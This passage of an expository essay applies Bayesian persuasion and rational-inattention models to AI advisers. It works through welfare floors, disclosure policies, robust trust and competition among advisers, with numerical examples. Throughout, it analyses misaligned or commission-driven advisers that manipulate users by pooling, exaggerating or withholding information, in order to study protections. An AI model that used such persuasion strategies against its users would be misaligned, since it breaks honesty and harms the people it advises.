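The left-hand side measures how much the distinction changes the answer, and the right-hand side measures how hard it is to learn. Lipnowski and colleagues order the messages by the answers they lead to. They prove that the student attends fully to the signal if it has no redundant messages and every neighbouring pair meets this condition. The teacher can therefore check only the neighbouring pairs instead of every possible way of skimming.

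Under full disclosure, the beliefs that assign certainty to "true" and to "uncertain" are $\sqrt2$ apart, but their answers differ by only 1, so the student tells them apart only if $\kappa$ is at most 1/2. The beliefs for "true" and "false" are also $\sqrt2$ apart, but their answers differ by 2, so they are worth distinguishing for any $\kappa$ up to 2.

Suppose $\kappa=1$ and the three answers are equally common. If the teacher discloses everything, the student's best plan is to sort the questions into two piles, with the true ones in the first, the false ones in the second, and each uncertain one in either at random. The student answers 2/3 for the first pile and −2/3 for the second. These answers are off by 1/3 on true and false questions and by 2/3 on uncertain ones, so the average squared error is 2/9, or about 0.222.

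The teacher can improve on this by disclosing only whether each answer is false. The student then answers −1 for the false questions, which is exactly right, and 1/2 for the others, which is off by 1/2, so the average squared error is 0.167. The student pays full attention to this signal because the two answers are 1.5 apart and the beliefs only about 1.22 apart. The student can no longer split the uncertain questions between the two groups, because the teacher has put them all in the not-false group.

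For equally common answers, the formulas in *Optimal Attention Management* give these policies for the teacher:

| Attention cost $\kappa$ | What the teacher should disclose |
|---|---|
| Up to 1/2 | Everything |
| 1/2 to 6/7 | "Uncertain" for every uncertain answer and for some true and false ones |
| 6/7 to 3/2 | Only whether the answer is false (or only whether it is true) |
| 3/2 to 2 | "True" or "false" for every question, with the uncertain ones divided unevenly between them |
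| Above 2 | Anything, since the student learns nothing |

Lipnowski and colleagues call the policy for costs just above 1/2 *downplaying*, because the teacher presents some extreme cases as uncertain. At $\kappa=0.8$, the teacher does this for about 21% of the true answers and 21% of the false ones. The student answers those questions with 0 and is off by a full point, but they make up only 14% of all questions. The policies for higher costs are forms of *exaggeration*, because the teacher presents uncertain cases as extreme ones. Mistakes then become smaller and more frequent. When the teacher discloses only whether an answer is false, the student is slightly wrong on two thirds of the questions.

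Neither policy requires the teacher to say anything false. The teacher can truthfully say "It isn't false" about both true and uncertain answers, and can downplay an answer by saying nothing about it.

### Is the student better off?

The teacher's policies improve the student's answers, but they also make the student work harder. Adding up the squared error and the attention cost for equally common answers gives the student's total loss:

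| Attention cost $\kappa$ | Teacher's policy | Squared error | Attention cost | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Full disclosure | 0.222 | 0.178 | 0.400 |
| 0.8 | Downplaying | 0.138 | 0.361 | 0.499 |
| 1 | Full disclosure | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.444 |
| 1 | Only whether it is false | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.500 |

At $\kappa=1$, the teacher reduces the student's squared error by 0.056 compared with full disclosure but increases their attention cost by 0.111, so full disclosure is better for a student who counts both.

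In the model, a user who correctly weighs their own costs never does better when the adviser withholds information, whatever the decision or the attention cost. Lipnowski and colleagues describe the adviser's signal as a menu of information policies from which the user picks a favourite. Full disclosure puts every policy on the menu, and withholding information can only remove some. The teacher gains from removing the student's favourite policy because the teacher doesn't share the student's dislike of effort.

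A user-optimal rule therefore requires the adviser to sometimes withhold information from an inattentive user if payoff depends only on the quality of the decision. If payoff also includes the user's effort, nothing in this model justifies withholding.

### What exactly does the user pay for?

Real users often complain that they received too much information. They would have no such complaint if extra information only gave them a longer menu, so the result may depend on how the model treats reading.

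In *Optimal Attention Management*, the user pays to learn about the state. Bloedel and Segal (2019), in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, suppose instead that the user pays to work out what the adviser's message is. Write $S$ for the state, $X$ for the message and $M$ for what the user takes from it. The cost is proportional to the mutual information between $X$ and $M$, which has two parts:

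$$I(X;M)=I(S;M)+I(X;M\mid S).$$

The term $I(S;M)$ measures how much the user learns about the state. The remainder is the effort of following noise in the message that is unrelated to the state.

The user still does best under full disclosure, although this may look like an argument for simple messages. When the message is the state itself, it contains no noise for the user to process. The user can get from full disclosure whatever they would have taken from another signal by processing $I(S;M)$ of information, which is never more than $I(X;M)$.

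An adviser that cares only about the decision may again want to withhold information. Bloedel and Segal find that full disclosure leads to the best decisions when there are two states, but not always when there are three or more. A later version, *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (Bloedel and Segal, 2021), describes the best signal for a choice between two actions. The adviser reveals low-stakes states and merges moderate-stakes states with high-stakes ones.

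For example, the adviser might say "definitely buy" about both good and excellent laptops and describe the borderline ones in detail. If it disclosed everything, the user would read carefully about excellent laptops, where a mistake matters most, and carelessly about good ones. When both get the same message, the user reads it with the same care. Bloedel's *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* describes this approach as giving a definitive recommendation in clear-cut cases and letting users learn for themselves in the rest. Giving only a recommendation in every case wouldn't work as well, because the user would sometimes ignore it.

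The adviser and the user disagree here only about how attentive the user should be. Bloedel and Segal show that if the user has a fixed capacity for attention and no other use for it, full disclosure is best even when judged only by the quality of the decision. Someone who has set aside ten minutes to choose a laptop will spend all ten however much the adviser discloses, and can ignore whatever they don't need.

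In Bloedel and Segal's model, an adviser that wants a sale gives detailed messages to exploit the user's inattention, so that the user buys more of the things they shouldn't. An adviser that wants the user to choose well can therefore give a shorter answer than one that wants them to choose badly.

Even a well-meaning adviser needs to commit to a policy. If it wants the user to make the best decision but ignores the effort this takes, it has an incentive to claim that every choice matters enormously, to get the user's attention. Without commitment, users discount such claims, and Bloedel and Segal find that the adviser can then convey no more than which action is better.

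Both models assume that ignoring information takes no effort. A user who doesn't care about the factory can effortlessly skip the paragraph about it, and a failure rate on page 19 is as easy to find as one on page 1. Jain and Whitmeyer (2020), in *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, make the same assumption about a doctor who reads research from drug companies. Her effort depends on how much of the research she reads, not on how much the companies publish. But they also cite a 2004 estimate that a doctor would need 600 hours to skim one month's research relevant to general practice. She can't choose freely among all possible summaries of that research, because someone has to write a summary before she can read it.

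One way to model this is to assume that reading any message takes effort, as Dall'Ara (2024) does in *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver*. The user chooses an effort $e$ between 0 and 1, which is the probability that they take in the message. The disutility of effort depends on $e$ but not on what the message contains. The benefit of effort rises with the informativeness of the signal, so a Blackwell more informative signal makes the user better off. Withholding information still doesn't help the user, because an informative message is no harder to read than an empty one.

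The conclusion changes if longer messages take more effort to read and the user can't skim. Suppose that, for the user with a threshold of 0.5, reading a recommendation lowers their payoff by 0.01 and reading a full report of the evidence lowers it by 0.15. The recommendation leaves them with $0.167-0.01=0.157$. If the adviser sends only the report, reading it would leave them with 0.017, which is less than the 0.033 they get by buying without advice, so they don't read it. Sending the recommendation and withholding the evidence therefore raises this user's payoff from 0.033 to 0.157.

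This last case seems closest to an ordinary conversation with a language model, where the user learns what an answer contains by reading it. A user could ask another model to summarise a long report, but that model would then be the adviser and would face the same choice about what to leave out.

The adviser may also control how hard its messages are to read. *Strategic Obfuscation* (Linhares and Monte, 2025) studies a firm that decides how hard its product information is to process. The firm sometimes does best by letting consumers learn a little, which keeps sales up but leads some of them into mistakes. Bloedel notes that presenting the same information differently can also matter, depending on how the effort of paying attention is modeled. A user-optimal rule therefore has to cover wording and layout as well as content. Otherwise an operator could write an unreadable report, then use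 its length to justify sending users only a brief recommendation.

The case for full disclosure also weakens if users affect one another. Ui (2022), in *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information*, models a policymaker, such as a central bank, that takes the cost of gathering information into account. Firms and consumers react to one another, and each can pay for private information. When public information becomes more precise, they gather less of their own, which saves them money but may lead to worse decisions overall. In some cases, partial disclosure or none is best for welfare. A policymaker that doesn't know how much private information costs can choose the policy with the best worst-case result, which favours full disclosure whenever full disclosure would be best under some possible cost. An AI adviser would be in a similar position if many of its users were bidding for the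 same flats.

Competition might produce the amount of information that is best for the user without any rule. In Jain and Whitmeyer's model, two companies each decide how much to reveal about their own drug, and a doctor can visit one or both. If studying the drugs takes enough effort, she would ideally study only one closely. If that drug's company held something back, she could study the other drug instead and choose just as well, so the company gains nothing by withholding. Both companies can then provide as much as she wants to learn. When studying takes little or no effort, full information is no longer an equilibrium. The protection also depends on having a second source, and someone who asks a single AI adviser about every product may not have one.

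### How much does a limited vocabulary cost?

Even an adviser that wants to disclose a number exactly may have to round it. Suppose the state is a quality score that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the user wants to guess it with the smallest squared error. The adviser can use only $N$ different messages, so it divides the range into $N$ equal intervals and reports which one contains the score. The user guesses the midpoint. A uniform variable on an interval of width $w$ has variance $w^2/12$, so with $w=1/N$ the remaining loss is

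$$\frac{1}{12N^2}.$$

Equal intervals are best. If the widths are $w_1,\dots,w_N$, the loss is $\sum_i w_i^3/12$, because the score falls in interval $i$ with probability $w_i$. For a fixed total width, that sum is smallest when the widths are equal.

The loss falls quickly as the adviser adds messages. A five-star rating removes 96% of the loss that the user would have without advice, and a ten-point scale removes 99%. If finer scales also take more effort to read, a fairly coarse one is best for the user. Suppose each yes-or-no distinction costs 0.005 to take in, so that a scale with $N$ grades costs $0.005\log_2 N$:

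| Number of grades | Loss from rounding | Reading cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0833 | 0 | 0.0833 |
| 2 | 0.0208 | 0.0050 | 0.0258 |
| 5 | 0.0033 | 0.0116 | 0.0149 |
| 10 | 0.0008 | 0.0166 | 0.0174 |
| 100 | 0.00001 | 0.0332 | 0.0332 |

Five grades give the lowest total, and an adviser that insisted on reporting the score to two decimal places would more than double it.

The right boundaries depend on the user's goal. Someone who only cares whether a battery scores at least 0.7 needs just two messages, "at least 0.7" and "below 0.7". With five equal grades, they couldn't tell whether a score between 0.6 and 0.8 was high enough.

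When the user is choosing among separate options, an adviser with a small vocabulary may have to leave some out. Suppose exactly one of four laptops suits the user, each is equally likely to be the one, and the adviser can send only two different messages. The adviser can do no better than recommend one of two laptops and never mention the others, so the user chooses correctly half the time. The user does equally well whichever two the adviser picks, so a user-optimal rule would let it always pick the two with the highest commission.

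The outcome is worse if the user wants to be at least 60% sure before buying. Each laptop is suitable only a quarter of the time and the two messages have to cover every case, so two recommendations can't both reach that level. The user will therefore follow a recommendation for only one of the four laptops. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (Aybas and Turkel, 2026) analyses this kind of problem for a sender that earns the same from any risky option and needs the user to be confident enough in one of them.

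### Is it paternalistic to choose what the user learns?

The teacher who discloses only whether an answer is false decides that a better score is worth the student's extra effort. The student disagrees and, given the full information, would have chosen differently. This is paternalistic, and Lipnowski and colleagues list "paternalistic information design" among their paper's keywords. An adult who wants a decent phone without spending an evening choosing it could reasonably object if an adviser withheld facts to make them concentrate.

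One reply is that an adviser can't avoid selecting what to send. Nobody can read all the information a language model could give about phones, and whatever comes first in the answer will get the most attention. Even a simple rating needs cutoffs between grades. On this view, an adviser that doesn't choose leaves the choice to chance or to whoever wrote the source material.

An adviser has to select what to send, but that doesn't settle what it should select for. It can leave something out because the user wouldn't find it worth reading, or because it would draw the user's attention to what the adviser considers the wrong things. Only the second reason overrides the user's judgement, and the need to select doesn't support it.

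Ignoring the user's effort is easier to defend in some cases. Someone may put off reading about their pension because the effort comes now and the benefit in thirty years, and later wish the adviser had pushed them. In other cases, the person who makes the effort may not be the one who benefits. If a doctor skims a report on side effects, she saves time but her patient bears the risk. An adviser that presents the evidence in a way that makes her read more carefully is protecting the patient, and it seems odd to call that paternalism.

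Users may also want to know less for reasons other than effort. A patient can want the right treatment and still dread hearing their prognosis. *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience* (Lipnowski and Mathevet, 2018) shows that simply recommending actions is optimal for someone who dislikes information in itself but needs it to decide. It also finds that a person who struggles with temptation may be better off not knowing what they are missing. In these cases, the adviser withholds information to benefit the user, whose payoff includes how it feels to know something. The adviser still has to find out which patients feel this way, since others would be angry to discover that their doctor had kept the prognosis from them.

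The greater danger with commercial advisers is that a seller can misuse any of these justifications. An adviser that leaves out a laptop's failure rate can claim that it was saving the user's time or helping them focus on what matters. One safeguard, at least for users who know when to ask, is to give the short answer first and the rest on request. The user who would lose 0.15 by reading the full report will stop at the recommendation, because stopping is in their interest. The student with $\kappa=1$ would ask for the full answers and get a lower score, which is their decision to make. A shopper who asks for the failure rate and gets an evasive reply has some reason to distrust the adviser.

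## Does a guaranteed minimum of user welfare prevent manipulation?

A welfare floor is less demanding than a user-optimal rule because it permits any signal that gives the user at least a set level of welfare. The obvious floor is the silence baseline, the welfare the user would get without advice, so that asking for advice doesn't leave them worse off. But every signal meets this floor if the user is Bayesian and knows the adviser's signal.

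### Why is a floor at the silence baseline empty for a Bayesian user?

Like the shopper, any user who knows the signal can ignore the message. Formally, for any signal $\pi$,

$$V_\pi=\sum_m P(m)\max_a\sum_\omega\mu_m(\omega)\,u(a,\omega)\ \ge\ \max_a\sum_m P(m)\sum_\omega\mu_m(\omega)\,u(a,\omega)=\max_a\sum_\omega\mu_0(\omega)\,u(a,\omega).$$

On the left, the user picks the best action after each message. In the middle, they must pick one action for all messages, so they can't do better. The last step holds because the posteriors average to the prior, and the right-hand side is the silence baseline. Every signal therefore meets the floor, including the sales-maximising one, which gives the shopper exactly 0.7.

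The floor can matter only if the user misjudges the signal or the prior. To see how much it then matters, it helps to know what the adviser can sell for a given user payoff. Sales consist of suitable products, which make up at most 0.3 of all cases, and unsuitable products that the user buys by mistake. Each mistake lowers the user's payoff by 1 from a maximum of 1. So whatever the user believes,

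$$\text{sales}+\text{user's payoff}\ \le\ 1.3,$$

and a floor of $F$ limits sales to $1.3-F$.

### When does the floor bind?

Suppose the user obeys every recommendation. With no floor, the adviser says "Buy" every time, so sales are 1 and the user's payoff is 0.3. A floor of 0.7 limits sales to 0.6. The adviser reaches that limit with the same sales-maximising signal it would have used with a Bayesian user.

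The match arises because the floor holds the adviser to the same condition that a Bayesian user applies. A Bayesian follows "Buy" only if buying is at least as good as skipping, given what the recommendation reveals. The floor requires this too, because an obedient user acts differently from a silent-baseline user only when they hear "Buy". So the floor protects an obedient user exactly as much as scepticism protects a Bayesian.

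Sceptical users can also protect obedient ones if the adviser has to use the same signal for everyone. Recommending everything sells only to the obedient users, while the sales-maximising signal sells to both groups 60% of the time, so the adviser recommends everything only if more than 60% of users are obedient. An adviser that can tell from a conversation who is likely to obey doesn't face this trade-off, so only the welfare floor protects obedient users from it.

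The floor's effect also depends on which cases it averages over. Suppose an adviser answers equally many questions about laptops, which earn it commission, and about cables, which don't, with the same prior and user payoffs for both. Perfect advice about cables gives obedient users 1.0. The adviser can then let their payoff on laptops fall to 0.4, where it sells a laptop 90% of the time, and still keep the average at 0.7. A floor for each kind of decision would prevent this.

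### What if the user has the wrong picture of the world?

Users can understand an adviser's policy perfectly and still misjudge what its messages mean. Senkov and Kerman (2025), in *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews*, study a user who knows how common each of two features is but wrongly treats them as independent. In their example, a company asks a consultant whether to continue a project. The company cares only about whether the project is profitable, and the consultant only about whether it is sustainable. Each scores 1 for a decision that is right by its own criterion. The true probabilities are:

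| | Loss-making | Profitable |
|---|---|---|
| Unsustainable | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Sustainable | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Without advice, the company would stop the project and get 0.7. A company that knew the table would also get 0.7 from the consultant's best signal, as the shopper does. But the naive company multiplies 0.35 by 0.30 and thinks that only 10.5% of projects are both sustainable and profitable, which makes it harder to persuade. The consultant therefore has to recommend continuing 72% of the profitable but unsustainable projects, up from 33%, so the company gets 0.758 because of its mistake, rather than 0.7.

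Senkov and Kerman show that the mistake does harm when it makes the user underestimate how often their interests conflict with the adviser's. Suppose the totals stay the same, but only 5% of projects are both sustainable and profitable, 30% are only sustainable, 25% are only profitable and 40% are neither. By Senkov and Kerman's formulas, the consultant recommends continuing every project that is both, plus three in seven of those that are only sustainable. The company thinks half of the recommended projects are profitable, but only 28% are. Its payoff is 0.621, below the silence baseline.

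A floor of 0.7 would therefore bind. The consultant could meet it by recommending only one in six of the sustainable but loss-making projects, which would leave the company as well off as a rational company would be.

But whoever enforces the floor has to use the true probabilities. Under the company's own probabilities, the harmful signal is worth $0.455+0.140+0.105=0.70$, the same as the silence baseline. The proof above applies to any prior, including a mistaken one, so users who understand the signal will always expect to do at least as well with advice as without it. A regulator that measured welfare by asking users what they expected to gain would therefore never find a violation.

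### What does a higher floor achieve?

A stricter floor could guarantee the shopper a share $s$ of the 0.3 that they would gain from full disclosure, so that $F=0.7+0.3s$. The adviser's sales are then at most

$$1.3-F=0.3+0.3(1-s).$$

It reaches this by recommending every suitable product and a fraction $\tfrac37(1-s)$ of the unsuitable ones. A Bayesian user follows these recommendations too, because at least half of the recommended products are suitable.

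| Guaranteed share $s$ | Chance of a sale | User's payoff | Unsuitable products recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 43% |
| 0.25 | 0.525 | 0.775 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 0.450 | 0.850 | 21% |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.925 | 11% |
| 1 | 0.300 | 1.000 | 0% |

Unlike the silence floor, this floor also protects Bayesian users. Manipulation doesn't disappear until $s$ reaches 1, but each increase in $s$ moves the same amount from the adviser's sales to the user's payoff.

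The natural choice is to guarantee the user a share $s$ of the gain from disclosing what the adviser knows. An absolute floor of 0.85 would be impossible for an adviser whose evidence is only 80% accurate, since the user could get at most 0.80 from it. But basing the floor on the adviser's own knowledge gives the operator a reason to keep the adviser ignorant. With 80% accurate evidence, full disclosure adds only 0.1 to the 0.7 the user gets under silence, so the floor is $0.7+0.1s$. The adviser recommends every product with good evidence and some with bad evidence, and its sales come to $0.504-0.124s$.

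The adviser sells more with full knowledge when the share is small, but more with incomplete knowledge when the share is above about 0.55. At $s=0.8$, an adviser that knows which products are suitable sells 0.36 and leaves the user with 0.94, while one with 80% accurate evidence sells 0.40 and leaves the user with 0.78. A demanding floor of this kind would therefore need a separate rule about what the adviser has to find out.

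### Should the floor apply on average, to each message or in each state?

All the floors so far apply to the user's average payoff. *Bayesian Persuasion under Ex Ante and Ex Post Constraints* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and Zabarnyi, 2020) distinguishes constraints that must hold on average (*ex ante*) from those that must hold after every message (*ex post*). A floor set at the same number can guarantee very different things in the two cases.

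If a Bayesian shopper's expected payoff must be at least 0.7 after every message, their posterior must be at most 0.3 or at least 0.7, so the adviser can no longer leave it at 0.5. The adviser's best signal now produces a posterior of 0.7 after a recommendation and 0 after a warning. Sales are $0.3/0.7\approx0.43$, and the shopper's average payoff is 0.87.

This is much better for the shopper, as long as the adviser knows which products are suitable. An honest adviser with 80% accurate evidence can raise the posterior to at most 0.632, which is too low to meet the requirement for a purchase. All of its messages would therefore have to leave the posterior at 0.3 or below. Since the posteriors average to 0.3, each would have to be exactly 0.3, so the adviser could say nothing useful. The floor would then leave the shopper 0.1 worse off.

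A milder rule requires that following the advice in each message be at least as good as ignoring it. The honest adviser passes because the products it recommends are suitable 63% of the time. The rule also stops the adviser that offsets bad advice about laptops with good advice about cables, since only a third of the laptops it recommends are suitable. But a Bayesian gains nothing from this rule, for the same reason as before.

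The strictest option is to apply the silence baseline in each state. Without advice, the shopper skips, which is worth 1 if the product is unsuitable and 0 if it is suitable. To keep the payoff at 1 when the product is unsuitable, the adviser must never lead anyone to buy an unsuitable product. An adviser that knows the state can meet this requirement and still sell 30% of the time. The honest 80% accurate adviser violates it because it recommends a fifth of the unsuitable products, which lowers the payoff in that state from 1 to 0.8. Any recommendation based on its evidence will sometimes be wrong, so it can comply only by never persuading anyone to buy.

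| Floor | Sales by a fully informed adviser | User's payoff | Honest 80% accurate adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 on average | 0.60 | 0.70 | Complies |
| 0.7 after each message | 0.43 | 0.87 | Has to stay silent |
| Silence baseline in each state | 0.30 | 1.00 | Has to stay silent |

One could instead require at least 0.7 in each state. The honest adviser would meet this requirement, with 0.8 in both. Silence would violate it, because it gives the user 0 whenever the product is suitable. Almost all real advice rests on imperfect evidence, so setting the floor at the silence baseline in each state seems unworkable. A floor on the average is weaker, but an adviser doesn't violate it just by being unsure.

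### How hard are these constraints to compute?

In the standard model, the adviser needs only one message per action. Babichenko and colleagues explain that this is not enough in general when the adviser faces constraints. In many of their examples, the constraints limit how much a message may reveal, for instance to protect the privacy of people who see online adverts. Two messages that lead to the same purchase can reveal different amounts, so a list of recommendations doesn't show whether the adviser complies. With $k$ states and $m$ constraints that must hold on average, the adviser may need as many as $k+m$ messages. If the constraints apply to each message, $k$ messages are enough.

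A welfare floor is easier to handle. If two messages lead the user to the same action, merging them changes neither the action nor the average payoff, so recommendations are still enough. Write $\pi(a\mid\omega)$ for the probability that the adviser recommends action $a$ in state $\omega$. The floor is then

$$\sum_{\omega,a}\mu_0(\omega)\,\pi(a\mid\omega)\,u(a,\omega)\ \ge\ F,$$

which is linear in the unknown probabilities. So is the condition that the user is willing to follow each recommendation, and so are the floors for each message and each state. If one can list the states and actions, a linear program finds the adviser's most profitable signal that complies.

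Listing the states can be impractical, because a laptop with 30 yes-or-no attributes has more than a billion possible states. For more general constraints, Babichenko and colleagues give an algorithm that lays a grid over the possible posteriors and chooses how often to use each one. For a fixed number of states and standard kinds of payoffs and constraints, it finds a signal within any chosen margin of the best one in a reasonable time. The signal may break each constraint by up to the same margin, unless some signal meets all of them with some slack. When the number of states can grow, an earlier result by Dughmi and Xu implies that no efficient algorithm can approximate the best signal in general, assuming P ≠ NP, as is widely conjectured.

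This difficulty mostly affects an adviser that wants to give the user as little as the floor allows, or a regulator trying to predict what such an adviser would do. An honest adviser doesn't have to solve the problem, because recommending whatever is best for the user meets any floor on average welfare that is achievable with the adviser's evidence.

Babichenko and colleagues also ask how much more the adviser can earn when a constraint applies on average than when it applies to each message. The ratio can be arbitrarily large. In their example, two states are equally likely and the adviser profits only if the user thinks state 1 is more likely than not. A rule that the probability of state 1 may be at most 0.51 has no effect when applied on average, because the average is always 0.5, so the adviser can disclose everything and earn 0.5. Applied to each message, the same rule cuts its earnings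 to about 0.02. They bound the ratio for some kinds of adviser, but only under convex constraints, which are roughly those that stop messages from being too informative. A welfare floor instead stops messages from being too uninformative, so their bound doesn't cover it.

### How much do users get without a floor?

The shopper gains nothing from an unconstrained adviser, but that is only one decision. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study a Bayesian user who faces $n$ yes-or-no questions and scores a point for each correct answer, while the adviser scores a point for each "yes". One can think of $n$ products, each of which the user either buys or skips. Let $R_0$ be the user's expected score without advice and $R_{\max}$ the highest score they can get from any signal that is optimal for the adviser. Yachbes and Tardos prove that

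$$R_{\max}\le\frac{n+R_0}{2},\qquad\text{and so}\qquad \frac{R_{\max}}{R_0}\le\frac32.$$

The second part follows because guessing from the prior already gets at least half of the answers right.

Despite the paper's title, this bound limits how much the user can gain and doesn't guarantee them anything. Full disclosure would give them $n$, so with an unconstrained adviser they miss at least half of the possible gain.

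The proof starts from the inequality that limited sales and payoff to 1.3 for one product. Every sale beyond the number of suitable products is a mistake by the user. The proof then shows that the adviser can always make many such sales. The adviser draws a second, imaginary state $Y$ from the prior and tells the user that the truth is either $X$ or $Y$, without saying which. The user considers the two equally likely, so they buy every product that is suitable in at least one of them, although they are indifferent about products that are suitable in only one. Compared with full disclosure, this gives the adviser at least half of the extra sales it would make by running the sales-maximising signal on each product separately. The adviser's best signal yields at least as many sales, and the extra sales lower the user's payoff.

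If the products are independent, the adviser can use the sales-maximising signal on each one separately, and the user gains nothing. With ten such products, each suitable with probability 0.3, the user makes seven correct choices on average with or without advice. The gain is still small if the products are nearly independent. When every combination of suitable and unsuitable products is at least $1-\eta$ times as likely as it would be under independence, advice on $n$ products adds at most $\eta n$ correct choices on average. With ten products and $\eta=0.05$, that is half a correct choice.

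Correlation can help the user because the adviser can't adjust its message about one product without affecting the others. Yachbes and Tardos give an example with six products and six possible combinations of suitable products. In one message, the user learns that products 1 and 4 are suitable, that 2 and 3 are not, and that exactly one of 5 and 6 is. They buy four products and make five correct choices. The adviser would like to sell them products 2 and 3 too, but it would then have to use this message for other combinations as well, and would lose sales elsewhere. Overall, the user gets 3.9 correct answers, compared with 3.1 without advice, a ratio of 39/31 or about 1.26. The highest possible ratio is therefore between 39/31 and 1.5, but nobody yet knows its exact value.

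In the six-product example, the user gets 28% of the gain from full disclosure even without a guarantee, so guaranteeing a smaller share would change nothing. In this model, a guaranteed share above one half always constrains the adviser, unless the prior already determines every answer.

### Can users protect themselves?

A user who suspects that the adviser is misaligned can guarantee themselves a minimum payoff. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) considers a user who knows only the probability $\alpha$ that the adviser is aligned. An aligned adviser reports its beliefs truthfully, but a misaligned one might say anything, so the user chooses the strategy with the best worst-case payoff.

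When a user with no private information chooses between two actions, their best strategy is generally to trust the adviser completely or not at all. If the shopper follows an adviser that knows the state, they get 1 when it is aligned and at worst 0 when it isn't, so their guaranteed expected payoff is $\alpha$. If they ignore it, they expect 0.7. They should therefore follow the advice only if $\alpha$ is above 0.7. With this strategy, their expected payoff is never below the silence baseline.

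This is cautious if a misaligned adviser is most likely to be greedy and recommend everything. An obedient shopper would still get 0.3 from such an adviser, so following advice would be worthwhile once $\alpha$ exceeded 4/7 (about 0.57). A shopper who prepares for the worst case gives up some good advice when $\alpha$ is between the two thresholds.

When the user has finer choices, partial trust makes sense. Dworczak and Smolin prove that the user should take reports at face value within a *trust region* and treat any report outside it as the closest belief inside it, by a measure of distance that depends on their payoffs. Suppose the user has to estimate the probability that a product is suitable and loses the squared error, and an aligned adviser is equally likely to report any number between 0 and 1. Solving Dworczak and Smolin's equations for this case gives:

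| Probability that the adviser is aligned | Reports to take at face value |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | None |
| 75% | 0.36 to 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.08 to 0.92 |

A user who is 90% sure that the adviser is aligned should treat its claim that an option is "99% likely to suit you" as a 76% likelihood. Users should be most suspicious of extreme claims because a misaligned adviser does the most damage with them.

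With more states, advice can be useful even if the adviser is probably misaligned. Suppose exactly one of four laptops suits the user and the adviser names one. Even if a misaligned adviser always names a wrong one, the named laptop is right with probability $\alpha$, which beats guessing whenever $\alpha$ is above 1/4. Dworczak and Smolin show that the threshold for useful advice is at most 1/2, provided every piece of information matters to the user, and can be as low as one divided by the number of states. The main difficulty in practice is knowing $\alpha$.

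Users can also limit their own actions. *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals* (Su, Kempe and Subramanian, 2021) begins with a professor who praises two former students equally until he hears that the department can interview only one of them, then admits one is a bit stronger than the other. Similarly, suppose a shopper will buy at most 40% of the products they ask about, and the adviser slightly prefers to sell suitable ones (perhaps because customers return the others). The adviser then recommends all of the suitable products and only one in seven of the unsuitable ones, which gives the shopper a welfare of 0.9. In general, a cap of $b$ between 0.3 and 0.6 gives the shopper $1.3-b$, so it has the same effect as a welfare floor of $1.3-b$, but nobody has to measure welfare.

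Su and colleagues prove that with two states and two actions, a tighter cap never hurts the user, as long as the cap would still let a fully informed user choose correctly every time. They also assume that, for each action, the adviser prefers the state that the action suits. That assumption would fail if the adviser earned double commission on unsuitable laptops. Under a cap of 0.3, the adviser would then recommend suitable and unsuitable laptops equally often, and a Bayesian shopper would stay at 0.7. An obedient shopper would buy only unsuitable laptops and get 0.4.

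The result also fails with three states. In one of Su and colleagues' examples, the unconstrained adviser recommends its favourite action in states 1 and 2 and reveals state 3, and the user's average payoff is 3. When a cap limits the favourite action to half of all cases, the adviser pools some state 2 cases with state 3 so that its second-favourite action looks attractive there. The user's average payoff falls to 17/6, or about 2.83. A user might also falsely claim to have a limit to get franker advice, but this would work only until advisers stopped believing the claim.

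### Can competition replace a floor?

Consulting several advisers with different biases may protect the user better than any rule imposed on one of them. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, assume that no adviser shares the user's goals, but that some weighted average of their goals comes close. If adviser $i$ has payoff $U_i$, there must be non-negative weights $w_i$ that sum to 1 and a constant $c$ such that, for every action and state,

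$$\Bigl|\sum_i w_i\,U_i(a,\omega)+c-u(a,\omega)\Bigr|\le\varepsilon.$$

In one example, a doctor consults several medical models. Each model's objective favours both the patient's recovery and the drugs of the company behind the model. If every company has a model, the biases cancel out when averaged across the models.

Each adviser commits to a policy, and the user knows every policy and can talk to every adviser. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no adviser can gain by changing only its own policy. Collina and colleagues prove that if an adviser with the user's own goals could teach them the best action, then in every Nash equilibrium the user gets at least what that adviser would give them, minus $2\varepsilon$.

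Suppose one adviser switches to the ideal adviser's policy. The user then learns the best action and takes it, whichever adviser switched. In equilibrium, none of the advisers would gain from this, so the weighted average of their payoffs wouldn't rise either. That average matches the user's payoff to within $\varepsilon$, so the user's equilibrium payoff is at most $2\varepsilon$ below what they would get with the ideal adviser.

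Whether sellers meet the condition depends on which biases they share. Suppose two laptop makers each run an adviser that cares about the user but gets a bonus of 0.2 for selling its own brand. If the user has to buy one of the two laptops, the average bonus is 0.1 either way, so the constant accounts for it and $\varepsilon=0$. If the user can also buy nothing, the average bonus is 0.1 for buying either laptop and 0 for buying nothing. The best constant then leaves $\varepsilon=0.05$, and the user could lose up to 0.1.

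Advisers that care only about making a sale are worse still, because no average of their payoffs resembles the user's. Suppose two such advisers serve the original shopper. One uses the sales-maximising signal and the other gives no useful information. No information can raise sales above 0.6, so neither adviser has a reason to change, and the shopper stays at 0.7. An equilibrium with full disclosure also exists, since neither adviser can hide what the other reveals, but the advisers need not reach it.

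Collina and colleagues extend the result to a user who doesn't always pick the best action, under extra conditions on what the advisers know. They also consider a user who tests every adviser and then relies only on the best one. This case needs no assumptions about how the information is distributed, but still needs the condition on the advisers' goals. In simulations of a simple version of this game, the user always did at least as well as predicted.

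To test the condition itself, they had a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios using one prompt, which stood for the user, and up to 100 paraphrases of it, which stood for imperfectly aligned advisers. The best weighted average of the paraphrases' ratings was much closer to the original ratings than those from any single paraphrase. They found the same pattern when comparing models with people's film ratings and answers to opinion surveys. This supports the condition for advisers that miss the user's goals in different directions, as paraphrases of one prompt are likely to do. It is weaker evidence about advisers that work for sellers, because sellers all earn more when the user buys.

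## Which constraints imply or contradict one another?

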